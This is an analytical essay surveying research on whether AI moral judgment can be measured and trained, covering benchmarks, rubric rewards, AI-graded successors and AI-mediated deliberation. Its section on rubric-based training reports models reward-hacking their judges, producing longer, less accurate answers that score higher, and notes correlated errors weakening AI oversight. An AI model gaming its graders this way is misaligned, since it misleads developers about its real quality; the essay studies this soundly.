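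*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli et al., 2025) tested 18 open models as "artificial moral assistants", which are meant to help people deliberate but leave the decision to them. The test covers two kinds of reasoning. The first is deriving a rule for a particular situation from an abstract value, for example working out what loyalty requires of a doctor whose patient wants to die. The second is checking whether an action breaks that rule. OpenAI models wrote the scenarios and arguments, and human judges from a pool of eight graded them.

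When the 18 models graded the same arguments, the best of them matched the human grades 42 percent of the time on the first kind of reasoning, which had five possible grades, and 71 percent on the second, which had two. The models also wrote their own arguments, and one got 98 percent of its rule-checking arguments accepted. But the grader for this part was a small language model trained on the human grades, and it agreed with them only 75 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that 98 percent of the arguments were good. The highest overall score was 62 out of 100. Galatolo and colleagues left out reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's best systems would do.

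### Advice from models, ethicists and the public

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in a New York Times column called "The Ethicist". *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared his answers to 20 dilemmas with GPT-4's. GPT-4 was first shown one of Appiah's replies so that its answers would sound like his. The 187 raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), and they did not know who had written each answer. Raters who scored single answers from 1 to 7 found the two sources about equally useful. Raters who saw both answers preferred GPT-4's 57 percent of the time.

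The experts' opinion would be the most informative, but only 11 of them chose directly between the two sources. They chose GPT-4's advice 55.5 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from about a third to three quarters, so experts could clearly prefer either source. The ratings also date from 2023, and the model they evaluated is now several generations old.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. If he is right, readers may have liked the advice partly because it matched what people in their culture already believe, as the Athenian model's advice would have done.

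Writing style can also affect the ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates on almost every dimension. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the raters were responding to GPT-4's writing style.

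Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that the usual dilemmas are too easy. A typical dilemma leaves out irrelevant details and uses words such as "steal" and "lie", so its author has already picked out what matters. In their first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published dilemmas. The answers came from six models and from members of the public. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five questions, such as who had best identified the morally important features.

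For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished stories, stripped of moral vocabulary and with the important facts hidden among unimportant ones. This time 586 people compared the answers, and three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The results are in log-odds, β, which convert to the chance of beating the public's answer:

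P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of winning fell from about 53 percent in the first experiment (β = 0.14) to 41 percent in the second (β = −0.35). GPT-4o's chance fell from 58 percent to about level with the public. The human answers were harder to beat than typical ones, because the researchers had picked the best of several people's answers to each story.

They also collected answers from professional moral philosophers, and the raters didn't prefer these to the public's answers. Philosophers may be no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have failed to recognise better reasoning. On average, 73 percent of the raters agreed on which of two answers was better, but with eight or nine raters per comparison, coin flips would produce an average majority of about 64 percent. If these raters can't tell philosophers' answers from the public's, they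 might also miss an improvement from one model to the next.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores moral reasoning against criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. It has 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising a person and others about what an AI should do when it acts alone. The experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, such as naming a group that the decision would affect, and 23,018 in total. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point, and a second expert reviewed every list. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. It agreed with human graders fairly well, scoring 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches.

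There is some evidence that the criteria are neutral about which conclusion an argument reaches, as intended. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference small enough to be chance. Deliberately weaker arguments got significantly different scores, so the criteria can also distinguish good reasoning from bad, at least by the standards of the philosophers who wrote them. Even the strong arguments got only a little over half marks, though they were only about 500 words long.

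On average, the 14 models in the study satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 percent of those about logical process, which includes weighing conflicting considerations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9 percent on logical process, and the best model, a version of Qwen3, scored 65.1 percent. In one dilemma, Gemini's response missed the possibility that students who relied on an AI chess tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

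*MoReBench* scores had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge (between −0.25 and 0.22). This is weak evidence that moral reasoning doesn't improve along with the skills that are easy to check, because a correlation of 0.22 among 14 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.67. Two features of the test could also hide a real connection. First, models that write out more steps have more chances to meet a criterion. The smallest model scored highest in several families, but after a correction for length, the largest model came first in four of five. Second, developers often publish only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, so Gemini may have lost marks for points that its summary left out.

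### What philosophers think of AI philosophy

A list of criteria can't easily reward an argument that nobody has thought of before, which is much of what philosophers look for in a paper. Philosophers' assessments of AI writing have mostly been informal. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions as worse than PhD students' but better than most undergraduates'. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who has seen suspected AI papers as an editor and referee, commented on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that they tend to "go on for pages saying very little" or have other serious flaws. He had never seen a paper that he thought was good but looked like AI, though if a good AI paper didn't look like AI, he would have taken it for a human's.

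In August 2026, the leading journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, much as "a heavy-handed supervisor" would with a PhD student. This shows that AI can do a large share of the work on a publishable philosophy paper. It is weaker evidence about AI's judgment, because Goldstein decided what was worth arguing and noticed when Claude got something wrong.

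The journal then decided to prohibit AI-authored content (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). Philosophers can have reasons for such a rule that don't depend on how good the writing is. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that when a respected colleague has chosen the words of an article, this is evidence that the article deserves attention. A reader of an AI's article lacks that evidence, even if the text is the same.

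The AI Philosophy Competition should provide a more systematic assessment. It asked for original essays written primarily by AI, and its judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Greco. Entries closed on 31 October 2026 and the results are due at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the judges lean towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. A good result in formal logic wouldn't be much evidence of good moral judgment.

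### Reasoning well and acting on it

These tests mostly measure a model's ability to reason about values, which it can have without being disposed to act on that reasoning. For example, a model might write the ministry an excellent memo on why remote villages shouldn't always come last. If the ministry then put it in charge of the vans, with a target for doses delivered on time, it might still send every van to the capital.

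How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Galatolo and colleagues point out that moral advice can be valid whether or not it comes from an ethical agent, so a minister who only wants arguments can judge them on their merits. But good arguments are not enough once the model dispatches the vans itself.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a related distinction between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. It cites Haas and colleagues' warning about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Models are trained on so many moral arguments that producing a fluent one is weak evidence of such commitments.

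Checking for consistency can expose some imitations of moral judgment. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. In some models, the justification systematically failed to match the chosen action, and neither larger size nor different prompts removed the mismatch. But these responses only described what the models would do. Testing a model's disposition would require observing what it does during a real task, preferably when the better action lowers its score and it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Even then, good behaviour in one kind of task might not carry over to another.

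### Is there a trend?

Measuring how fast AI moral judgment is improving would require giving the same test to several generations of models, as METR does with software tasks. Nobody seems to have published such a series, though a few studies compare two models. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* gave ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 the same questionnaire 50 times each, and the two versions rated many of the arguments in it differently.

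*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested GPT-4o and the later o1-mini on two dilemmas, 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time and o1-mini 99.2 percent. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. GPT-4o never recommended pushing him, while o1-mini did 40.1 percent of the time. That is a large change, but we can't call it progress or decline without first deciding whether it is right to push the man.

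The closest thing to a trend concerns size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. The distance *D* between a model's preferences and people's shrinks with the model's size *S*:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 percent closer to people's preferences, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large (2¹⁰). Improvement through size is slow, but size explains only half of the variation, and developers also improve models without making them larger. The measure is again agreement with the majority, so a model wiser than most people could score worse.

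The claim that moral judgment improves more slowly than execution is therefore an inference from how developers train models. It may well be right, but nobody has measured whether it is. *MoReBench* includes a private test set of 500 dilemmas, which could be run on each new generation of models with the same grader. The scores wouldn't be on the same scale as METR's time horizon, but if they stayed flat for two years while the same models went from hour-long software tasks to day-long ones, that would be much better evidence for the claim than anything available now.

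## Can AI be trained in judgment without an answer key?

Developers may be able to teach AI good value judgment without an answer key. If they did, a health ministry could ask AI about the nurses as readily as it asks for delivery routes, and judgment might keep up with execution. Training on checkable tasks might improve moral reasoning as a side effect. Developers could also reward answers that meet written criteria, or have philosophers grade an AI that then helps grade its successor. They could also find which methods of reasoning do best on checkable questions and trust those methods on the rest.

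### Does training on maths improve anything else?

Transfer means that training on some tasks makes a model better at others. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where developers can grade answers automatically besides maths and coding, and how far gains in those areas will transfer. She guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small proportion of what people want from AI, but that transfer would let developers cover much more with small, hand-picked sets of examples. She mentions that models seem to have learned two general habits from maths and code, going back after noticing a mistake and splitting a problem into parts. Both would help in ethics. For example, a model that goes back over its argument for vaccinating nurses first might notice that the argument applies equally to bus drivers.

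There is good evidence for some transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on maths by reinforcement learning tended to improve in other subjects too, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of what they had learned before.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much training with an answer key transfers to tasks without one. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 questions each. One copy trained on maths problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another trained on open-ended requests, and a reward model scored each answer by how much people would probably like it. On the two tests of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compared the answers with another model's.

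| Training | Maths (MATH-500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

So maths training produced 45 percent of the gain that direct training produced on AlpacaEval, and 71 percent on Arena-Hard. Adding more checkable questions didn't seem to help, since a model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The pattern was similar for a model twice the size, and a second AI judge ranked the models in the same order. Some of this transfer may be shallow. The original model had no training in conversation, so maths training may have taught it little more than to give a complete answer.

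The first column is more surprising. The copy trained without an answer key improved at maths almost as much as the copy trained on maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about which answers are correct. The result counts against the view that AI can only improve quickly where a program can check the answers. But the training was short, with about 61,000 scored attempts compared with DeepSeek's 5.3 million, and the copy trained on maths still scored higher on the hardest competition problems (14.3 percent to 11.7).

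Training a model on one kind of task can also make it worse at others. In a pilot described in *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning on correctness alone left a model slightly worse at creative writing and role play than before. It scored 7.45, while a version trained on preferences scored 7.59.

How much transfers probably depends on what the model learns from the checkable tasks. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two puzzles, one of them about scheduling activities. Scores rose, but often because the models had found superficial shortcuts, and a shortcut for scheduling doesn't help with ethics. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used artificial equations about strings of letters. A model could learn to reason well about its training problems without learning strategies that worked elsewhere. Changing the type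 of training problem helped, even though the new problems resembled the final test less than the old ones did.

None of these experiments measured moral judgment. The nearest evidence is that *MoReBench* scores did not correlate with maths and programming scores, but this result came from only 14 models.

### Rewards from written criteria

A rubric reward is a training reward based on written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Another model judges which of them an answer meets, and the reward is

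r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a pitfall counted for 0.9. Training then works as it does with a verifier, which is the special case of a single criterion that a program can check.

Suppose answers to the ministry's question about nurses were graded on four criteria. Saying who would have to wait longer is essential, comparing the groups' risk of dying is important, considering a lottery is optional, and presenting a disputed moral principle as settled is a pitfall. An answer that avoids the pitfall and leaves out only the lottery scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90.

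Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea on medical questions, using criteria written by doctors to score the trained models. When the judge only marked each answer out of ten during training, the model scored 23.9 percent. When the judge was also given criteria for that question, the model scored 35.9 percent. Criteria written by people did about as well, at 34.8 percent. Having the judge give one overall mark using the criteria worked better than the formula.

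The most relevant result for ethics is the score of 32.0 percent when the language model wrote the criteria without first seeing a good answer. About two thirds of the improvement remained. This is encouraging, but the model had read a great deal of medicine that doctors had already tested on patients, and it had no comparable source on who should be vaccinated first.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which training on both rubric rewards and verifiers did better than training on either alone. A developer could already use *MoReBench*'s criteria as rewards for training on moral questions, although *MoReBench* would then be much less useful as a test.

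### Learning to please the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an AI judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random error

The judge's bias does harm when it depends on how an answer is written, because training subtracts the group's average score, which cancels any bias that is the same for every answer. Suppose one answer deserves a 6 and another deserves a 5, but the judge adds 2 points to the second because it ends with a tidy summary. The worse answer then gets a 7, and the model learns to write tidy summaries.

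Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model on medical questions with a weaker AI judge and regularly had a stronger judge grade its answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 steps and then fell, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72 percent. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower throughout, but not why they started to fall.

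Yang and colleagues partly remedied this by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick worked every time. With about half the criteria left out, the drop from the peak on science questions was 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

A better judge helps more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy, according to the judge used to train it. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that three leading models all judged unmet rose from 39 to 65 percent during training on medical questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

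But even the strong judge rewarded the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with that judge. The models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when they were given the rubrics' criteria, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, probably because listing all the ways an answer can go wrong is much harder.

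Moral questions seem especially vulnerable to this problem. "Mentions the villages that would wait longest" is an easy criterion to write, and a model can satisfy it with one sentence. It matters more whether the answer gives those villages the right weight, but a judge can't assess that without already having the right weight to compare against. Yang and Mahmoud also had stronger judges to detect the problem, and Mahmoud's panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Without comparable judges for ethics, a developer might see every score go up while the model's judgment got worse.

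### Letting each AI grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" to produce better judges. Philosophers grade an AI's reasoning, and developers use the grades to make it somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. That AI then grades the next one, and so on. Graders should assess how well an AI reasons, not whether they agree with it, though a sufficiently absurd conclusion would count against the AI.

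The ladder works only while recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is, since many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to match him. Toner makes the same point about design. She says she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. But the raters in Kilov and colleagues' experiment didn't prefer moral philosophers' answers to the public's. Philosophers would probably be better graders than those raters, but they and every AI after them would have to keep recognising work better than their own.

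In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. This judge model overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked them wrong whenever they were right and it wasn't. A grader like this would hold its successor back. The graders on the ladder are supposed to avoid the problem by judging reasons instead of answers, but a grader that has the wrong answer may still find fault with the argument for the right one, as philosophers usually do when they are sure a conclusion is false.

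Models that grade themselves have had some success. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers questions, judges its answers, and then judges its own judgments. The last step brought its judgments closer to those of human evaluators, but the improvement slowed in later rounds.

A small bias can also build up over many rounds. Suppose that half of an AI's arguments favour helping the worst-off first and half favour saving the most lives, and that they are equally good. The grader accepts 80 percent of the first kind and 75 percent of the second. If the next AI learns from the accepted arguments, 51.6 percent of its arguments will favour the worst-off. If each AI starts from the previous one's mixture and the grader's bias stays the same, the ratio between the two kinds grows by a factor of 0.80/0.75, or about 1.067, every round. After *n* rounds the share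 is

1.067ⁿ / (1 + 1.067ⁿ)

which is 66 percent after ten rounds and 78 percent after twenty. No single round changes it by more than two percentage points, so nobody might notice. If every AI started again from the original mixture, the share would stay at 51.6 percent.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much the same difference in real models. They gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism and trained each generation on the output of the one before. When each generation started from the original model and imitated the previous generation's writing, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials, it grew in only 12. But when they kept training the same model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's, the trait reliably grew.

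So it would be safer to start each AI on the ladder from the same original model, but a grader could still pass its bias on to the next one. Roe and colleagues also found that as traits grew stronger, they often ruined the models' writing. One optimistic model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis. A growing moral bias might be harder to notice, since people can argue fluently for almost any moral view.

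It isn't clear how close real AI development is to either case. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that many biases are already getting stronger with each new generation of models. One bias it describes is a preference for AI-written text over human-written text, which would be a problem if a model were grading philosophy. Using a variety of models may not be enough to prevent this. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites an experiment in which bias grew as work passed along a chain of models, even when the chain combined two different models.

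Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might not lead to one answer even if nothing goes wrong. The best possible Kantian, who puts duties first, may reason exactly as well as the best possible utilitarian, who tries to maximise total welfare. Graders who mark only reasoning skill would then have no basis for preferring either.

### Choosing methods by their record

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan for using AI to answer moral questions without anyone having to recognise good philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train many very capable AIs to reason in different ways. Some would trust intuitions more than others, for example, or prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data closely. Developers would then see which AIs did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask the winners moral questions. They could also combine several winners'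 answers to limit the effect of any one AI's peculiarities.

People already decide whom to trust this way. If an economist's forecasts have been right for twenty years, we take her more seriously on questions that nobody can check. The plan would probably screen out AIs that are overconfident or ignore evidence against their conclusions, faults that also harm ethical judgment.

Dai objects that AI methods that work in science may not work in philosophy. People understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and the two look different on the surface, so it would be suspicious if the same methods suited both. Dai also argues that cryptographers must be intelligent and careful to survive in their field, yet most are not especially good philosophers. If that is right, philosophy must require something else, perhaps good philosophical intuitions.

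The tests might not select for that at all. Suppose developers combine ten ways of weighing evidence with ten ways of treating moral intuitions to make a hundred kinds of AI. Tests in physics and forecasting could reveal the best way of weighing evidence. But the ten kinds of AI that use it might all get the same score, because nothing in the tests depends on moral intuitions. They could still give the ministry ten different answers about the nurses. The problem is worse if we want an AI to reason about ethics in a distinctively human way, as Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, because the best forecaster might not reason like a human.

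Developers could try to make the tests more like philosophy. For example, they could train AIs only on old texts and see which came closest to the truth about questions that used to belong to philosophy, such as what matter is made of. But science may have settled those questions because they were unusually suited to it. Developers could also see which AIs trained only on texts from before 1700 rejected slavery, but that would use today's moral views as the answer key.

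Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan may fail, but replies that if it does, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of the answers. That may be true, but it is only a reason to try the plan, not to believe its results. Shulman told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that even if AI makes great advances, society may need to do a lot of work before it can test AI's advice and trust it. One reader of Forethought's newsletter expects philosophers to go on believing in moral realism even after a superintelligent AI announces that it is false.

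### What the evolutionary analogy supports

If evolution could produce philosophers without selecting for philosophy, training that rewards only correct proofs and working programs might too. AI also has a large body of philosophical writing to learn from, which our ancestors didn't have.

But humans are a single case, and only a species that can do philosophy would ask how it gained that ability. Our existence therefore doesn't show that intelligent species usually gain it. We are also the only judges of how well we do philosophy. If all humans were bad at ethics in the same way, we would probably still think we were good at it.

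Evolution may have shaped our moral feelings more directly than our ability to solve logic puzzles. People who cheated their neighbours or neglected their children probably left fewer descendants, so moral feelings did get a kind of feedback. That feedback favoured feelings that helped people get along in small groups, which may be why most people don't care a thousand times as much about a thousand strangers as about one. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that a superintelligent AI would be free of standard human biases such as this neglect of scale. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* gives some reason to doubt that, because it reports that models usually exaggerate the biases of the people who wrote their training data.

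The analogy also provides little evidence about how quickly AI would become good at philosophy. Humans could reason well enough to hunt, trade and build cities long before anyone wrote a treatise on ethics, and philosophers still disagree about most of the important questions. If AI developed in the same order, it would eventually become good at philosophy, but its execution would be far ahead for much of the time before then.

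### When is agreement evidence?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several of these methods and trusting them where they agree. Suppose three methods each get a yes-or-no question right 70 percent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93 percent of the time. Now suppose that half the time all three instead repeat the answer their shared training data suggest, which is also right 70 percent of the time. A unanimous answer is then right only 76 percent of the time.

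Agreement between methods can even be evidence against an answer. If each method were right only 40 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 23 percent of the time. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the methods do better than chance.

Models share many of their mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it makes AI oversight less reliable as models improve.

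Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each judge accepts 10 percent of false claims, both accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 4.2 percent of the time when the correlation is 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers this to 3.3 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit when they inferred verdicts from models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. They also cite a finding that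 a panel of nine leading AI judges provides about as much information as two independent votes.

Some mistakes that models share are detectable without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Checking for such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared mistakes in the models' written verdicts. The ministry could ask several models whether nurses have a stronger claim than the oldest patients, and then whether they have a weaker one. But the check would not detect the mistake if all the models consistently favoured the wrong group.

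Agreement among AIs is more convincing when their training data don't predict it. If several AIs trained on Athenian texts all defended slavery, we would learn little except what Athenians wrote. If they used different methods and all rejected slavery, their shared data would explain the agreement much less well. Developers could therefore look for unpopular moral conclusions that AIs reach independently. They would have to do this before rewarding the AIs for answers that people or other models find sensible, because those rewards could train such conclusions out.

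## Can AI speed up human deliberation just as much?

Even a wise AI wouldn't settle much if people couldn't recognise its wisdom. But judgment could also keep up with execution if AI helped people deliberate for themselves. If AI helped a minister and the public decide who gets the first vaccine doses as much as software speeds up planning delivery routes, the gap between execution and judgment wouldn't widen, even if the AI's own moral judgment was poor.

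Human deliberation can take decades, so there is plenty of time to save. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys, a problem much like the ministry's. In the early 2000s the rules considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics objected that this could be unfair to older patients and overlooked how urgently some people needed a kidney. The process of changing the rules took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, and it produced a formula that weighed ten factors and was widely praised by doctors and patient groups.

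### Which steps can AI shorten?

Making a decision like this involves gathering facts, finding arguments, hearing other people, reflecting, and reaching a conclusion that others accept. People move back and forth between these steps, and AI can help with some of them much more than others.

Fact-finding is the easiest part of deliberation to speed up. In an afternoon, a model could read every published trial of a vaccine and forecast the deaths in each district under each plan, work that might take the ministry's staff a month. A model can also produce arguments quickly, so a minister who favours nurses can ask for the ten best objections at midnight and have them a minute later.

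Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy in particular may move quickly because philosophers mostly work by reasoning alone, without waiting for experiments. Once there are huge numbers of very capable AIs, the physical world will often hold up progress in other fields. On this view, AI could speed up moral philosophy more than medicine, since an argument for a vaccine lottery doesn't need the years of trials that a new drug does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects research to speed up most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, and less where experiments are slow.

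But this is an argument about producing philosophy. The minister would still have to read it all or trust a summary.

AI summaries could save people a lot of time in hearing each other's views. If a thousand citizens each write 65 words about the vaccine, reading them all takes more than four hours. AI can condense them into a statement that takes half a minute to read, which is about 500 times faster, provided the summary is fair. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites a study in which AI summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. If only twenty of the thousand citizens live in the villages that would wait longest, the summary may leave out their views.

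Reflection and acceptance are harder to speed up. Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation "inherently slow" and argue that shortening the work of understanding other people and revising one's beliefs would destroy much of its democratic value. They want AI to make information easier to access and to leave the thinking to people. Their argument is partly about what deliberation is for, so it doesn't settle whether AI could help people reflect more efficiently.

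### What the experiments measured

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,700 people in the UK. The mediator is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing a private opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the top drafts. The members ranked those, criticised the winner in writing, and then ranked revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes.

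In 75 of the groups, the AI competed with a human mediator, another participant who had some training and earned a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, but not after exchanging opinions without a mediator. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original about two times in three. They also ranked revisions higher when the AI had seen their criticisms than when it hadn't, so the criticisms seem to have helped.

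The study measured preference and agreement, not how much time the AI saved. But Tessler and colleagues reported in 2026 that the AI wrote statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. If a human needed five minutes for each of the two statements in a round, the round would take 25 minutes with a human mediator and 15 with the AI, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Writing the statements even faster would hardly help, because people spend nearly all of the remaining 15 minutes reading, writing and ranking.

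The saving is much larger in big groups, which a human mediator couldn't manage. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has shown that this works, and Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking approval from so many people might produce short, bland statements.

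Agreement is also weak evidence that a group has judged well, as the free Athenians' agreement about slavery shows. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform its participants, so any false beliefs they start with can end up in the common ground. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe objects that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that a system that maximises consensus may conflict with the autonomy he wanted discussion to protect.

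In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. The task had a best answer, but each member knew different facts, so the group had to pool them. An AI facilitator drew out the least engaged members, and groups shared more information, but they didn't choose significantly better than groups with no facilitator. Human facilitators didn't significantly improve the choice either, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The study shows that speeding up one step of deliberation may help little if the group does another step badly.

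The best evidence on reflection comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, people in about a third of the groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might think. Another third answered similar questions in writing, alone. The rest watched an unrelated video.

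The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, as measured by an index of qualities such as justifying a position and respecting counterarguments. About 62 percent of them scored above the median video group. Solitary writing did not detectably improve discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed to begin with.

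The same AI model, Gemma 4, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores might have been biased towards arguments it had helped to shape. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages, which makes this less of a concern. The index measures how people argue, but not whether they reach the right conclusion.

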